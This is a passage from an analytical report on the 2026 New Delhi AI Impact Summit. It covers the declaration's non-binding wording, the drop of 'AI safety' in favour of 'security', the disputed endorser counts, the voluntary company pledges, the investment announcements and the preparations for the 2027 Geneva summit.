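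The United States could still endorse the New Delhi Declaration because it required so little of it. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes a non-binding framework that combines international cooperation with respect for national sovereignty. A government that endorses it gives no international body any power over its companies and can stay out of the initiatives it dislikes. On the day of the speech, the United States also signed a separate declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Aletihad (2026). Endorsing the New Delhi Declaration was still somewhat awkward, because Kratsios had just warned countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and many critics would describe the declaration in those words.

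The best reply to Kratsios is that local governance works poorly when a country depends on foreign technology. Alanoca and Okolo argue that a government gives up real sovereignty when it builds critical infrastructure on proprietary systems it cannot audit. In Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Bengio said that relying on a trustworthy partner is fine, but that a country should be "preparing Plan B" if it sees signs that its partner is untrustworthy. Ravindran noted in June that two countries controlled the most capable models and that access probably depended on their governments as much as on the companies. India would therefore have to negotiate with other states. Kratsios would presumably prefer bilateral talks, which favor the United States because it is the stronger party in almost all of them.

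His speech is also a problem for the researchers who want a smaller forum. Their first track would need the United States more than any other country, and in 2026 the US government considered a focus on safety harmful. If India had offered a summit on frontier risk alone, the United States might well have stayed away, or attended and refused to sign, as it did in Paris.

### The questions in dispute

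Whether India dropped safety or recast it depends on the danger in question. The declaration avoids the word "safety", but India kept a working group on it and put more emphasis than earlier hosts on systems that fail in the countries where people use them. "Recast" reasonably describes that work, but not India's treatment of the question that had brought governments to Bletchley Park, which was what to do about a company whose next model might be dangerous to everyone. Ravindran's evidence has little bearing on that question.

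Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India thinks wide agreement on a non-binding text is worth having because it shows that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad support. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each summit with some progress but finds non-binding principles too limited for the speed of the technology. Velasco and her co-authors would rather have a few capable governments agree on something demanding. The widely agreed text will be worth more if governments later turn parts of it into law, as Russell hopes, because otherwise it mainly records that nobody objected.

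Deshmukh and colleagues fear that voluntary promises create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Gupta gives an example from India's own record. India's G20 presidency produced a framework for digital public infrastructure that included human rights and transparency, but the country then brought in a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to activists, weakens the right to information.

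On the other side, Velasco and colleagues credit the early summits with strengthening safety teams inside AI companies, and say that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the companies' commitments. Two of the co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, so they had inside knowledge of such a company but were not neutral. Unlike many voluntary promises, the pledge made in Seoul named something the companies had to produce and a summit at which to present it. But Hickok and colleagues point out that the series has no formal system for checking whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

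## What was agreed, who signed and what followed

The New Delhi Declaration is well under a thousand words and contains almost no promises. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text with a list of endorsers. The declaration has a preamble followed by one part for each of the seven Chakras. Each part makes a general point and then mentions at least one voluntary initiative.

| Part | General point | Initiative, and the verb attached to it |
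| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI Resources | All countries need affordable access to AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI ("take note") |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons ("take note") |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security and trust help to maximize the benefits | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note ("recognize") |
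| Science | Researchers need better access to AI infrastructure | Network of AI for Science Institutions ("take note") |
| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging practices ("take note") |
| Human Capital | People need AI skills and literacy | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook ("take note") |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI should use less energy | Guiding principles ("recognize") and an infrastructure playbook ("take note") |

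In diplomatic drafting, to "take note of" a document is to acknowledge it without approving or rejecting it. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable, but it does not oblige a government to join anything, pay for it or report on it. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, sets no deadline or budget, and assigns nobody to check progress. The closest it comes to a promise is in the preamble, which says the participants "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty.

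The wording was settled before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the plenary. The final version has the same substance, with some spelling and grammar corrected and the list of endorsers filled in. The Indian editors also deleted a blank left for the number of countries, so the final text refers oddly to "participants from countries and international organizations". Governments may have argued over an earlier version, but the 10 February draft already lacked the word "safety", so the American speech against global governance ten days later cannot have caused the omission.

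### From "safe" to "secure"

Tejas Bharadwaj, a contributor to Nidhi Singh's Carnegie India collection, counted the references to "AI safety" in the declarations of all four summits.

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
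| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

Bharadwaj's table gives totals of nine countries for Seoul and 92 for New Delhi, although it lists ten for Seoul. The Seoul total is low partly because only the participants in a leaders' session signed the declaration there.

The zero for New Delhi is correct. The official text does not contain "safe", "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The earlier figures are less certain. A second count, on Sunil Abraham's website, includes every use of "safe" or "safety" across a wider set of summit documents and gives 82, 38, 6 and none. The two counts of the Paris text are unlikely to both be right, because the Paris statement calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", which uses "safe" without referring to "AI safety". Bharadwaj may have counted looser references too. Abraham's site is not reliable in detail, as it lists no use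 of "open" in the New Delhi text, which mentions open-source applications. Still, both counts show the same decline.

The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, but its part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Security is mainly about protecting systems from attackers and keeping hostile groups from misusing them. Safety usually also covers harm that a system causes when nobody is attacking it, because it is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal. The declaration says little about either. It calls for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and supports voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation".

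Britain and the United States had already made a similar change at home. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both had refused to sign the Paris statement, and the new vocabulary probably made the New Delhi text easier for them to sign. Britain's decision to sign is still hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. It had complained that the Paris text was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on national security, but the New Delhi text hardly deals with either subject.

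The working group's main project seems to have changed names in the same way. Bharadwaj writes that the group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in the Global South. The declaration instead recognizes the Trusted AI Commons. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official index of results, lists a framework for the Trusted AI Commons but no AI Safety Commons. The two are very probably the same project, since their purposes overlap and both came from the same group.

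### The 92 endorsers

Reports give different totals because governments kept joining after the summit. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, when MeitY announced a total of 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The foreign ministry's list has 92 names because it also includes Colombia.

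Those 92 are 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural development. Some accounts, including Bharadwaj's, mistakenly count 92 countries and then add the EU and IFAD.

The list includes China, the United States, Britain and the rest of the G7. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, and so are Iran and Israel. India deserves credit for getting such hostile governments to support one document, though it required very little of them. In *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in the Hindu nationalist magazine Organiser, Kulkarni (2026) argues that moving from potential harms to potential benefits made the text broad enough for the United States and China to support. That is plausible, and critics of the summit could accept it too, because they wanted governments to discuss the harms.

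Argentina, South Africa and Turkey are the only G20 countries that did not endorse the declaration. Pakistan, Nigeria and Vietnam did not endorse it either. Nigeria's absence is surprising because, according to Abraham's site, it co-chaired the working group on inclusion. All the other foreign co-chairs named on the site endorsed the declaration.

Africa is thinly represented for a summit held in the name of the Global South. The list includes 12 of its 54 countries and all 27 EU members, but not the African Union Commission, which endorsed the Paris statement. A government's absence from the list does not prove that it objected. Some governments may have sent nobody with the authority to endorse a text, or may not have got around to it.

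### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. In the first, companies promise to study how people use their AI systems and to publish anonymized, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments have evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* gives this commitment's title as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". In the second, companies promise to improve how they test models across languages, cultures and local uses, especially where existing tests are weak.

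Nidhi Singh and Kulkarni both put the number of signers at 13, but published lists are shorter. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), from a consultancy, names eleven:

- Seven international companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- Four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine, leaving out Amazon and Cohere. Neither list identifies the other two of the 13. None of the eleven named is Chinese, although China endorsed the declaration.

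These pledges require much less than the ones companies made in Seoul, where developers promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Nothing in the New Delhi pledges would stop or delay a release, but they do address the lack of usage data that concerned Ravindran. The first pledge also names a product and a date, as the more successful part of the Seoul commitments did.

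Each company can decide what to reveal, so a firm could publish a few flattering percentages and say it had met its commitment. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting framework. That would put the reports in one place, but the figures would be comparable only if the companies also agreed on what to measure.

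Some people outside the companies have welcomed the second pledge. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. Their co-author Jhalak Kakkar was on the provisional list of panelists for the working group's meeting in Chennai. This is some evidence that outside experts influenced what the summit produced, though it does not show that the consultations were decisive.

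Work of the kind the second pledge describes was already under way by the summit. Anthropic announced evaluations designed for local needs with the Indian organizations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts. Such a project helps fulfill the pledge whatever its original motive, but only testing that a company had not already planned would show that the pledge changed anything. The usage findings are not due until June 2027, so a company that has not yet published any has not broken its promise.

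### The Charter and the two Commons

The working groups' documents have far fewer supporters than the declaration. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for wider access to basic AI resources, locally relevant innovation and resilient AI industries. Nidhi Singh counts 25 countries and international organizations as supporters, while Kulkarni counts 22 countries. The counts may differ because Singh includes organizations or because some supporters joined late. Kulkarni also counts 24 endorsers for the principles on reskilling and 22 for those on efficient AI.

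Roughly a quarter of the declaration's endorsers signed any one of these texts, even though the texts are also voluntary. Kulkarni calls them the "necessary precursors to binding agreements". Some voluntary principles later become law, but a government that only took note of a charter has not made even a voluntary commitment to it.

The Global AI Impact Commons, the more developed of the two shared collections, is an online repository of AI projects that have already produced results in fields such as health, farming and education. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh write in the Carnegie India collection that each entry follows a standard format covering the project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needed. A health ministry, for example, could compare two diagnostic tools and judge whether it could afford to run either.

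Mittal and Singh give the example of Adalat AI, whose system Indian courts use. Its entry attributes the system's success partly to modest resource needs and a common law tradition, which India shares with several African countries, and the company is now running pilots in Africa. The example illustrates the kind of information the Commons can offer, but it is not evidence that the Commons caused the expansion. Mittal and Singh mention no government that adopted a system after finding it there.

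Mittal and Singh have an interest in the project, since Carnegie India helped to build it, but they are candid about what could go wrong. The entries need constant checking and updating, which requires a permanent institution and stable funding. They also suggest adding projects that failed. This would make the collection much more useful, because officials cannot learn from successes alone how often a given kind of project fails.

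The Trusted AI Commons, which lacks the money to develop its own tools, has made less visible progress. It may get material from the OECD, whose catalog of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI is older and broader. According to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026), the Global Partnership on AI plans to call for more open-source tools for the catalog and to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons. The Indian project would then need to offer something the OECD catalog does not, such as tests in languages that most developers neglect.

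### Investment and Pax Silica

The commercial results were much larger, at least as announced. Carnegie India and Kulkarni put the promised investment at over $200 billion, and The Asia Group put it at over $250 billion. Most of either total comes from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035, mainly for data centers and the energy to run them.

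The total also depends on whether it includes money that companies had already promised. Microsoft's $50 billion was an existing commitment, and it covers the whole Global South. Google's $15 billion center in Visakhapatnam had also been announced earlier. Announcements that run to 2035 are better evidence of companies' hopes for India than of the summit's effects.

The government promised to add 20,000 specialized chips to the 38,000 already in the national computing scheme, and it set a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

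This expansion conflicts with one of the summit's three Sutras, "Planet". Adarsh Ranjan, also writing for Carnegie India, reports that Indian data center capacity is projected to rise from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. Over the same period, annual water consumption would grow from an estimated 150 billion liters to 358 billion. Most of the centers are in cities already short of water.

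India endorsed the summit's principles on efficient AI, which support measuring energy and water use. But a company can build a data center there without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and MeitY's 2023 green guidelines are only advisory. The ministry circulated a new draft data center policy to industry in August 2025. Binding limits on water use in that policy would be a better sign of India's commitment to the principles than its endorsement.

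On 20 February India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure and to reduce dependence on China. Vaishnaw signed for India, with Krishnan present. The other members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, according to Fortune. The magazine saw the move as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil.

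The day after the leaders' plenary, India joined a group designed to limit China's power over the supply chain, even though China endorsed the declaration from India's own summit. This complicates the idea that India is leading a non-aligned "third way" in AI. The Asia Group regards the move as hedging, because India has also pursued mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia outside the group. That seems right, since India wants American chips and investment now, but also wants alternatives in case the Americans become unreliable.

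### Plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo convention center in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The official description therefore includes the word "safe" again, but the word refers to how people use AI. The Swiss have not promised to make the development of frontier models the main focus of the series again.

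The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the project. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It also rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results, which addresses one of the complaints about New Delhi. Preliminary events, called the Road to Geneva, will be open to civil society as well as governments and companies.

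Switzerland intends to keep some of India's priorities. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is leading the preparations, said in July that developing countries' participation in AI would be one of the main questions in Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted governance that works in practice and closer links between rule-making, science and uses of AI.

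Others want Geneva to be more demanding. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a collection of stakeholders' views, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but do not carry them out. Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland open talks on an international institution, modeled on CERN, that would audit AI models independently. This would extend India's argument about access to cover the testing of models. The Swiss government has not proposed such a body, though Gianotti's appointment makes the comparison with CERN tempting.

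A simpler improvement would be to make companies present their usage data in Geneva. The two Swiss announcements in August describe the aim as partnerships and initiatives that outlast the summit, but include no review of what governments and companies promised in New Delhi.
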